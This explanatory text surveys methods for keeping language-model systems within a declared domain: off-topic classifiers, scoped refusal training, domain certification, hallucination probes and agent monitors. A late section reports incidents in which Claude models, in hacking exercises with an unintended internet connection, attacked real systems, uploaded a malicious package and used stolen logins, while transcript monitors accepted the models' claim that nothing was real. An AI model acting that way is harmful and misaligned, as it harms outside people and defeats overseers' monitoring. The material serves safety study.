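6. Request 1 again, the morning after the airline replaces revision 42 with revision 43.

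Simple rules can block request 3 based on its language and request 6 based on the version number. For the others, a monitor has to classify what the mechanic is asking.

### Comparing a request with the assistant's instructions

Developers usually describe an assistant's purpose in a system prompt, a text the model receives before every request. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency trained small classifiers to judge whether a request is off topic for a given system prompt. Developers have no real requests to learn from before release, so the team had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and requests, half of them off topic. The pairs included very short requests, long ones and some in other languages.

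The team tried two designs. A bi-encoder embeds the system prompt and the request separately and compares the embeddings. A cross-encoder reads both as one text, so it can relate words in the request to words in the prompt. The table gives results on 17,201 synthetic pairs. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, assuming equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic requests.

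| Method | Off-topic requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | about 1% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | about 1% |
| Similarity of ordinary embeddings | 42% | about 1% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the request | 99% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o, told in its system prompt to refuse | 97% | about 6% |

If only 1% of real requests were off topic, about half of the cross-encoder's flags would be wrong, as in the earlier example of rare novelties.

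The synthetic test probably overstates the classifiers' accuracy, since GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test requests. Results were similar on pairs written by three other language models, but they changed on requests from existing collections. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with random system prompts, which made nearly all of them off topic. The bi-encoder caught 99% and the cross-encoder only 83%, although the cross-encoder had done better on the synthetic data. The bi-encoder also did better on two other collections of harmful requests. An airline should therefore test its classifier on requests that real mechanics wrote.

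Either classifier would probably flag request 2. Each takes about 0.03 seconds per request on a modest graphics processor, which is fast enough. Requests 4, 5 and 6 are on topic, so a classifier of this kind should accept them.

### Relying on the model to decline

Newer language models often refuse off-topic requests without a separate classifier. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, turned each model into 21 assistants by giving it different system prompts, such as one for a bank helper and one for a medical scheduler. They asked each assistant 50 in-domain questions in English and used 3,351 exam questions on other subjects as off-topic requests. A selection of the results:

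| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The largest models of 2025 were therefore about as good as a trained classifier at refusing plainly off-topic questions, while some smaller or older ones almost never refused. But when Lei and colleagues disguised the exam questions as in-domain requests, GPT-5 refused only 63% of them.

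Switching on reasoning or changing the model can greatly affect how often an application refuses questions outside its domain. Qwen-3 with 32 billion parameters refused 96.5% of the off-topic questions in its ordinary mode but only 37.9% when it reasoned before answering. For the version with 30 billion parameters, reasoning raised the rate from 81.9% to 99.5%. A developer who makes either change therefore has to repeat the tests, even if the declared domain stays the same.

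Language also affects refusal rates. Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters refused 94% of the off-topic questions in English, 63% in Hindi and 50% in Chinese. This supports using a separate language rule for request 3, because checks tested only in English may not work in German.

Lei and colleagues also tried following each request with a reminder to focus on the system prompt. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 98.4% of off-topic questions and still accepted 98.3% of in-domain ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-domain questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. The airline would have to measure both rates on its own model before using such a fix.

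### Training the model to refuse everything else

Developers can train a model to stay on topic instead of instructing it to. Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). They collected requests that the model should accept and others that it should refuse, usually 2,048 of each. They then measured refusals on new requests of the same kinds and on kinds absent from training.

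In one experiment, Mistral-7B had to accept six kinds of task, including summarising and judging the sentiment of reviews. The refusal examples in its training came from two other kinds, mathematics problems and program execution. The last column covers the remaining kinds, question answering and general requests such as writing a recipe.

| Method | How it works | Accepted kinds wrongly refused | Refused, kinds in training | Refused, new kinds |
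|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model which tasks to accept | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains on correct answers and a fixed refusal sentence | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | Trains the model to prefer the answer or the refusal, as appropriate | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the model's internal values for requests it should refuse | 10% | 100% | 79% |
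| Probe | Adds a small classifier that reads the internal values | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated wrong refusals but let through most requests of the new kinds. A developer who tested only the kinds used in training would have measured a 95% refusal rate and expected the same in service. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning did much better when the training refusals were more varied. In the reverse experiment, which used six kinds of refusal in training, the fine-tuned model refused 52% of requests from the same two new kinds.

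Circuit breakers use a different training objective. Let *h*_old be the model's internal values for a request before training and *h*_new the values after it. Training minimises a weighted combination of two quantities:

- For requests to accept, ‖*h*_new − *h*_old‖², which keeps the values where they were.
- For requests to refuse, max(0, cos(*h*_new, *h*_old)), which reaches zero once the new values are at right angles to the old ones.

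The second term removes the pattern that the model would have used to answer. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the internal values only near the end of a request, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout. That may explain why circuit breakers worked better on new kinds of request. But circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small differences in the number of training steps could change the results greatly.

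More recent work also changes internal values, but while the model runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies this method, called activation steering, to models that answer questions about images. Steering beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 settings when only 200 training examples were available. Because 200 is a small number for fine-tuning, this result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare for an airline that can generate thousands of examples.

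Training can also enforce limits within a topic. Yunis and colleagues got a model to summarise news but refuse to summarise other texts. The airline could add questions that need two passages to its refusal set, and the assistant might then decline request 5. However, the developers would first have to recognise such questions as a separate kind.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

Request 4 is on topic, and the search program would return a passage about the axle nut. The danger is that the model gives the ordinary torque as if it applied after the modification.

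Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, generated more than 10,000 questions of this sort from 2,000 news articles. Applied to the maintenance manual, their method would work like this:

1. A language model lists the facts in a passage, such as the nut's torque and the tool for tightening it.
2. The program hides a third of the facts and has the model guess them without the passage. The model might invent a service bulletin that changes the torque.
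3. The model discards any guess that the passage supports and turns each remaining one into a question.
4. A final check removes questions that the passage does answer.

People checked 216 questions from the news collection, including some answerable ones, and agreed with the program's label for 95% of them. Peng and colleagues then measured how often language models pointed out that the article did not contain the answer:

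| Instructions to the model | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the document | 13.9% | 69.1% | 71.0% |
| The same, with two examples | 62.4% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Reason step by step, and say so if the document has no answer | 61.1% | 77.5% | 92.0% |

Peng and colleagues credit the larger model's gain in the last row to better reasoning. But those instructions also explicitly told the model to report a missing answer, which the basic ones did not, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a developer can remove many errors by adding a sentence to the prompt.

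The search program's relevance score would be a poor detector for these questions, because a question can be very similar to a passage that doesn't answer it. When Peng and colleagues searched all 2,000 articles, the article behind an unanswerable question ranked first 46% to 56% of the time, depending on the search method, and in the top ten 75% to 85% of the time.

Peng and colleagues added an otherwise unused token to the end of the question and document, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal values for that token to predict whether the document was sufficient to answer the question. For all three models they tried, the classifier was more accurate than asking the model directly. With the classifier, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model that was asked directly.

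In recent studies, error rates depend mostly on how close the retrieved text comes to answering the question. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) tested an easy case by giving models five irrelevant documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 recognised more than 99% of these cases, and GPT-5-nano recognised 94%. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Llama 3.1 received several passages for each question and was right 83% of the time about whether the question was answerable.

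*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by editing questions and passages that models had previously handled correctly, for example by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. The best model refused and named the right defect in 73.0% of cases with one document, but the best result with several documents was 47.4%. These figures understate how often models notice that something is wrong, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure.

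In the same experiment, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Those answerable questions contained small edits that should not stop a competent model from answering, so its refusal rate on ordinary questions would probably be lower. Muhamed and colleagues found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved selective refusal.

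*MTRAG-UN* (2026), which tests longer conversations, reports that DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models now often say that they do not know when a question is unanswerable. No model tested in its 2025 predecessor handled such questions well. Most models still do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. They also tend to guess what an incomplete question means, so a mechanic who asks for "the torque for the nut" might get the value for the wrong nut.

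How the assistant declines also matters. *DeclineCraft* (2026) distinguishes saying "I don't know" from premise denial, which is saying that the question assumes something false. When the model searched its documents once, 13.8% of its responses to unanswerable questions were premise denials. For request 4, the assistant might deny the premise by saying that service bulletin 118 does not exist. A benchmark could count that as a successful refusal, but a mechanic who believed it might use the old torque. The assistant should say only that the bulletin is missing from its documents.

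### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

All the error rates so far come from samples of requests. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) instead derive a limit that holds for every possible request, including deliberately crafted ones. Their method, VALID, checks the answer using two models. *L*, a capable language model, writes the answers. *G*, the guide model, is much smaller, and developers train it from scratch only on text from the domain.

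For a request *x*, the method works as follows:

1. *L* writes an answer *y* with *N* tokens.
2. The program calculates *L*(*y* | *x*), the probability that *L* would write this answer to this request, and *G*(*y*), the probability of the same text under the guide. The guide does not receive the request.
3. The program returns the answer if log₂[*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *k* × *N*, where developers choose the threshold *k*.
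4. Otherwise, *L* writes a new answer. After *T* failed attempts, the assistant declines.

This is a likelihood-ratio test, like the earlier comparison of a fine-tuned model with a general one. Multiplying *k* by the answer's length corrects for length, as averaging over tokens does for perplexity.

The limit follows in three steps. An answer can pass only if *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). On any one attempt, the probability of returning it is at most the probability that *L* writes it, so it is also at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). Adding up the *T* attempts gives the limit for the whole system *M*:

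*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

The right-hand side does not depend on the request, so the chance of getting the exact answer *y* cannot exceed this value however a user words the request.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the ratio with constant token probabilities. The table extends their example to answers of 20 tokens, with *k* = 2 and one attempt. This threshold lets *L* give each token, on average, up to four times the probability the guide gives it.

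| Answer | Probability per token, *L* | Probability per token, *G* | Ratio | Result | Limit for any request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axle-nut torque, in a full sentence | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | Returned | 0.2²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Part of a Python script | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | Rejected | 0.04²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁸ |

*L* would write either answer with probability 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The limit for the torque sentence is higher than that, so it has no effect. The program always rejects the script as an answer to this request. Another request might make *L* so unlikely to write the script that it passed the test, but *L* would then produce it with a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁸. Asking the model to repeat the script word for word raises *L*(*y* | *x*), which makes rejection more certain.

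These tiny numbers each apply to one exact answer, but there are many possible scripts. If each of the 20 tokens could be any of 25 alternatives with the same guide probability, there would be 25²⁰ scripts. Their limits would add up to (25 × 0.04)²⁰ = 1, which puts no useful limit on the chance of getting some script. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate a useful total. They define a "domain certificate" as the largest limit for any single forbidden answer and estimate it from a finite set of examples.

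Emde and colleagues suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests a second and is allowed to return an answer from the forbidden set once a year. Such a system handles about 315 million requests a year, so this target is right if the set contains only one answer. If the set contains 1,000 answers, the total probability of returning one of them could be up to 1,000 times higher, and developers would need to limit the probability of each to about 3 × 10⁻¹².

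### What certification costs

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters as *L* and a guide with 184 million. Non-medical questions and answers served as forbidden examples. With one attempt per request, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of acceptable answers. They also counted how many benchmark questions the system could answer correctly without the test rejecting the reference answer:

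| Certificate | Correct and accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A developer who wants only a good off-topic detector can choose a looser threshold. At the best setting for detection, the test rejected 99% of forbidden answers and 1% of acceptable ones, but its limits were weaker. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the wrong refusals at some thresholds and raised the limit only fivefold. The extra attempts take computing time and help only if *L* varies its answers.

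At a 15% refusal rate, the maintenance assistant would refuse 30 of its 200 questions a day. That may be acceptable, because the mechanic can open the manual instead. It would be much less acceptable if the airline had stopped training mechanics to look things up in the manual.

Short answers are a problem because the guide can give them a fairly high probability even when it gives each token a low one. "120 newton metres" is such an answer, and the same words could answer a question about a car. When testing the method on generated answers, Emde and colleagues concentrated on those of at least ten tokens. They suggest training *L* to repeat the subject of the question, so that the guide's probability reflects that subject. The assistant would then answer "The torque for the main-wheel axle nut is 120 newton metres".

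The guide is also too weak to check whether an answer is correct. Emde and colleagues expect that it usually could not tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Deflate the tyre before removing the wheel" and "Deflate the tyre after removing the wheel" could both pass, although following the second could kill someone. An invented torque value for request 4 would also read like the manual. The certificate limits how far answers depart from the style and subject matter of the domain text, but the worst maintenance errors may match both.

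Its practical value also depends on how well the guide's training text represents the domain. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes language models trained on a single field, notes that fields have fuzzy boundaries and leaves a formal test of membership as an open problem. If the guide learned from the whole aircraft manual, it would probably accept answers about engines, which the airline excluded from the domain. Training it only on the sections about wheels and brakes would leave it with much less text.

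### On topic but untested

The table shows the expected result of each check on the six requests, based on how the methods work rather than on test results.

| Request | Language and version rules | Off-topic classifier | Scoped model | Answerability check | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Axle-nut torque | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2. Python script | Accept | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
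| 3. Torque, in German | Flag | Uncertain | Uncertain | Accept | Flag if the answer is in German |
| 4. Missing bulletin | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| 5. Two passages | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 6. New revision | Flag | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Requests 3, 5 and 6 are all on topic but differ from anything the developers tested. The declared domain excludes German and revision 43, so rules can catch requests 3 and 6. Request 5 passes every check because it concerns brakes, is in English, asks for a limit, and can be answered from revision 42. But its answer requires two passages, and every test question had its answer in one, so the developers have no evidence about how often the assistant combines passages correctly.

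A good test result does not make up for such a gap. *Lumos* (2025) describes how to certify a language model statistically by drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution and counting acceptable responses. If the assistant answered 490 of the 500 value questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 96% to 99%. That interval applies only to questions drawn in the same way, and none of the 500 needed two passages.

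A perfect test score doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the rules of its domain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) examined a model that generates sequences of operations for engineering work. The model was right on 100% of the held-out test sequences, but the analysis also looked for violations of domain rules that the test didn't cover. It included operations that the model rates as unlikely, which a system would never produce if it always picked the most likely operation, but eventually would if it sampled at random. If a developer changes the selection method after testing, the test result may no longer hold.

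The assistant also may not recognise that a question is beyond it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether language models object to flawed engineering problems. Some models rejected nearly all of them without being warned. Others missed many flawed beam problems despite doing well on related questions that tested their ability.

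Request 5 is a "novelty" in EASA's terms, because the list of parameters omitted the number of passages an answer needs. Once someone has noticed the request, the developers could add that parameter with a limit of one and have the assistant cite the passages it uses. A rule could then withhold any answer that cites two. The rule would fail if the model used only the first passage and gave the uncorrected brake limit. A classifier trained on one-passage and two-passage questions could catch some of these failures.

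Alternatively, the developers could write several hundred two-passage questions, test the assistant on them, and extend the validated domain if it did well. Revision 43 needs similar work before the airline adds it to the declared domain. The developers should compare the two revisions, check that the search program no longer returns old passages, and repeat the tests with updated answers wherever the manual has changed.

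The developers could look for other gaps by regularly comparing a random sample of accepted requests with the kinds of question they have tested. If 3% of accepted requests were of one untested kind, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise that it differed from the tested kinds.

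## Whether a general-purpose language model's departures can be flagged

The airline in the last example could state what its maintenance assistant was for, but the developer of a general-purpose language model usually cannot, because it offers the same model for writing poems, correcting tax forms and running commands on a server, as well as for uses nobody has thought of yet. A novelty detector still needs a reference set of inputs to compare new ones with, and somebody has to choose that set.

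Suppose a tenant asks the model to check a lease against Estonian law. The model's training text probably included Estonian statutes and many leases. The developer may have tested it on American law exams but never on an Estonian lease. Other users may have sent it thousands of leases from other countries. The request could therefore count as familiar or unfamiliar, depending on whether the detector compares it with the training text, the developer's tests, or other users' requests.

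| Reference set | What a flag would mean | What the detector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model learned from little text like this | Familiar text on which the model makes mistakes |
| Evaluation tasks | The developer has tested nothing similar | Untested differences that the similarity score ignores |
| Past use | Users rarely send this | Common requests that the model handles badly |

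### Choosing a reference set

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a collection of text. This collection is the closest equivalent to an image classifier's training set, but outsiders can seldom use it. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is extremely large and usually not public, and measures distance from a set of correct responses instead.

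In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used perplexity as a substitute for distance from the pretraining text. They checked this on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that perplexity closely tracked how common a statement's word sequences were in that data. But a flag based on perplexity mostly indicates unusual wording. Typing errors and odd word order raised perplexity. Translation into French or Spanish made true and false statements much harder to tell apart using the model's internal values, yet did not measurably raise perplexity.

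Even an exact measure of distance from the pretraining text would be a weak safety check. The text covers nearly every subject, so few requests would fall outside it, and finding Estonian statutes in it, for example, would not show that the model applies them correctly.

Evaluation tasks provide evidence of what a model can do correctly, and new inputs can be compared with them. *LPDS* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this approach for variations of mathematics problems, which measures a new variation's Mahalanobis distance from those the model answered correctly. This suits problems that share the same underlying reasoning. If a model was evaluated on an American law exam and is then given an Estonian lease, it is much less clear how to measure the distance between them or what distance would be too great.

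The tests are also sparse. A developer who distinguished 50 subjects, 20 kinds of task, 10 languages and 10 sets of tools would have 100,000 combinations to test. Showing an error rate below 1% for each would take about 300 error-free cases per combination, or 30 million in total. A detector that flagged every untested combination would flag much of what customers use the model for.

Past use represents what users ask far better, and it is the natural reference for a batch test of whether the mix of requests has changed. But a model can answer common requests wrongly. If thousands of tenants have received bad advice about deposits without noticing, the next question about deposits will still look familiar.

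### Whether unfamiliar text leads to more errors

A detector with an imperfect reference set could still be useful if large models made most of their mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared how well 46 scores detect hallucinations, meaning statements unsupported by the supplied documents or by the knowledge the model is expected to have, in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They used three small models from 2023 and four tasks: working from supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual texts, and declining questions about things that do not exist.

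Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance did badly, each ranking among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer need not have unusual internal values, because the model generates it in the same way as a true one.

The test was somewhat unfavourable to novelty detection, because the reference examples came from the same datasets as the test questions. Similarly, novelty predicted the quality of summaries from Ren and colleagues' model only when the test included unfamiliar articles. The result is therefore evidence against using distance to find errors within a task, but it doesn't show how well distance identifies whole tasks that a model does badly.

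No other score was reliable everywhere either. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the same model but changed the task, the rankings of the scores barely agreed between tasks (Kendall's τ of about 0.1). For the largest model working from documents, the best predictor of a hallucination was response length (AUROC of 0.75). An unsupported statement appeared in 85% of the longest fifth of its responses, compared with 27% of the shortest fifth.

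Perplexity has a further weakness when a monitor applies it to the model's output. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models copying a string of zeros and ones. They prove, for a broad class of language models, that if a model copies some infinitely long string correctly and confidently, it copies other strings wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

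A model that correctly copies a string of 1,000 zeros may also produce 1,000 zeros when the last digit should be a one. If it gives each zero a probability of 0.999, both outputs have a perplexity of 1.001. The correct string would have a perplexity of only about 1.008, because the one unlikely digit has little effect on the average. One wrong dosage in a long answer could go undetected for the same reason. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend, with more noise, in Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters.

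### Semantic entropy and probes

The alternative is to look for signs of error directly, as an out-of-model-scope monitor does. Two methods are common for language models.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The monitor asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten answers all give the same deposit limit, *H* is 0, however differently the model words them. If five give one limit, three a second and two a third, *H* is about 1.03. An error that the model repeats every time also has an entropy of 0. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the method as detecting only some hallucinations, those known as confabulations.

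The other method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values. For a token with internal values *h*, a linear probe calculates

*p* = *σ*(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

where the function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and developers learn *w* and *b* from labelled examples. It needs no repeated answers, so it can run while the model writes.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. A second language model searched the web to label each detail as supported or not. In another version, they trained the probe together with adapters, which are small additions to the language model. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors in the output of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The last column is for the probe with adapters at a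 false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Output | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| Trivia answers | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The medical and mathematics results are the most relevant to a general-purpose model, because the probes were not trained on examples from either dataset. The probes still did far better than perplexity or semantic entropy on the medical answers. But probes also have a limited domain, since those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

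The detection rates are also too low to rely on. Suppose a long medical answer contains 20 names and figures, two of them false. At the rates in the table, the monitor would flag on average 1.4 of the false details and 1.8 of the 18 true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the model from answering whenever the probe gave a high score, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The probes are also not designed to detect false relationships between real things, such as a real Estonian statute cited for a rule it does not contain.

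Other studies give very different figures for the same methods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for probes on one benchmark, using whichever layer worked best. Methods that compare repeated answers did no better than chance on that benchmark. If repeated answers reveal no difference in uncertainty, the probes may also be using some other property of the benchmark's answers, such as their style. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached 0.595, and a combination of 31 measurements reached 0.825 in its best run.

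Semantic entropy can become worse at detecting wrong answers as questions become more specialised. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), its AUROC for a small Llama model fell from 0.884 on trivia to 0.737 on biomedical questions and 0.688 on medical ones. The model's accuracy also fell, from 64% to 48% and 22%, so the monitor was weakest where the model was wrong most often. For a Gemma model, AUROC rose from 0.752 on trivia to 0.777 on biomedical questions, then fell to 0.701 on medical ones.

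Probes may also respond more to a question's difficulty than to whether the answer is wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's internal values early in its reasoning predict a correct answer. Across questions, these values added little to a prediction that already accounted for difficulty, but they did help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A monitor that mainly measures difficulty can still help decide which requests to review, but it is less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

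Unfamiliar wording weakens probes too. Haller and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and with one Llama model the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. The AUROC fell steadily as typing errors and unusual word order raised perplexity, even though the team retrained the probes on the altered statements. It fell just as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. A novelty score could therefore indicate that an error monitor has become less reliable, but it would not have flagged the translated statements.

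### When the changed condition is outside the text

All these methods examine text or the model's internal values as it processes text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case where the most important change was in the test environment. Anthropic was testing its Claude models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The evaluators told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

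In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

The instructions were the same as they would have been in a properly isolated exercise, so no novelty score could have distinguished the two cases from the instructions alone, just as an unchanged road sign doesn't show that the speed limit has changed. A reference set of evaluation tasks would not have helped at that point, because the instructions described an ordinary exercise. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

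Later text did contain evidence that the network was real, but the models handled it badly. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated, but concluded after closer analysis that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, stronger hints that the network was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection, which made the harm possible, therefore only partly explains why the models caused it.

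Anthropic also checked which of its existing monitors would have triggered. One, called auto mode, evaluates each action before the model carries it out. Another reviews transcripts afterwards.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions the later review would have flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Some, probably only because the model described the harm |

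The 1% figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript. With the reasoning included, the reviewing model accepted the claim that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on a model's description of its situation can repeat the model's mistake.

A rule that checks the connection avoids this problem, much as the altitude rule on DLR's drone does not use the camera. The connection rule has to measure the actual connection, because the exercise's intended settings would have shown no internet access. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

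Searching the text for signs of a connection is much less direct. Anthropic scanned about 481 million past transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Using past activity as a reference set is also dangerous. One incident dated from January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August, so a detector built from Anthropic's transcripts in the meantime could have treated that run as normal.

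Checking for an internet connection is not enough if the model is supposed to have one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Such tests would need a rule listing the systems the model may contact or change.

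"Delete the old customer records" is harmless if the model's account can only read the database, inconvenient if the database is a test copy, and could destroy the business if it is the only copy. The command's text and novelty score are the same in all three cases. Before allowing the command, a program can check the account's permissions, identify the database and count the records that would be deleted.

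### Scoring a request, a step or a whole run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Its developers have to decide what the monitor should score.

Scoring only the request takes little compute, but conditions can change afterwards. For example, the agent may open a web page with hidden instructions or find that a tool has more access than expected. Scoring every step catches more of these changes and can stop an action in time, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a monitor would interrupt 87% of ordinary 200-step runs at least once.

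Some risks also come from a sequence of steps that are individually normal. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove, then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Their monitor predicts where a run is heading:

1. Experts define a few true-or-false conditions, such as "stove on" and "robot in kitchen", and specify which combinations are unsafe.
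2. The software goes through recorded runs and counts how often each combination leads to each other one. It treats a permitted change that never occurred in the records as unlikely, but still possible.
3. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

Suppose a robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on. At each step after that, it returns with probability 0.7, stays away with probability 0.2 and causes a dangerous situation with probability 0.1. Returning ends the risk, so the probability of danger is 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 12.5%. If a robot beside the lit stove has a 20% chance of leaving, its risk is 2.5%. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of safety would let the robot cook but intervene as soon as it left.

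In tests on simulated household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it completed without a monitor. Stopping the agent outright reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was asked to reconsider. In driving scenarios, the monitor provided warnings up to 16 seconds in advance at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

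These results depend on the list of conditions. If the experts had not included "connected to the internet", a monitor of this kind would have assigned the isolated and connected exercises the same state. New runs also have to resemble the recorded ones, so the monitor can end up outside its own operating domain.

### Writing down a domain for an agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose giving agents an explicit ODD. They point out that out-of-distribution detection does not establish whether the agent's surroundings are within the conditions assumed in its safety case. Their ODD describes those surroundings in five dimensions, shown here with invented limits for an agent that issues refunds for an online shop:

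| Dimension | Covers | Limit for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Space, obstacles, movement | None needed |
| Perceptual | Available sensors and visibility | The order database is responding |
| Contextual | Time, occupancy, access restrictions | No refunds during a stock count |
| Governance | Authorisation and policy | Orders from this shop, up to €100 |
| Social | Restricted roles and privacy | No access to staff records |

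The proposal also varies how much freedom the agent has inside the ODD. An "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools and actions it may use, and how long it may work before a check. If the order database became slow, for instance, the shop could let the agent prepare refunds but require a person to approve them. Outside the ODD, a fallback restricts the plan or hands control to a human.

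Checking the surroundings is the second of three layers. The first checks the agent's plan against the user's request and the applicable rules before the agent observes anything, and the third checks its actions as it carries them out. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all three work is 0.99³, or about 97%. Getting that 99% is difficult because steps in one run depend on each other and conditions change after testing. The paper, a position paper with no experiments of its own, leaves both problems open.

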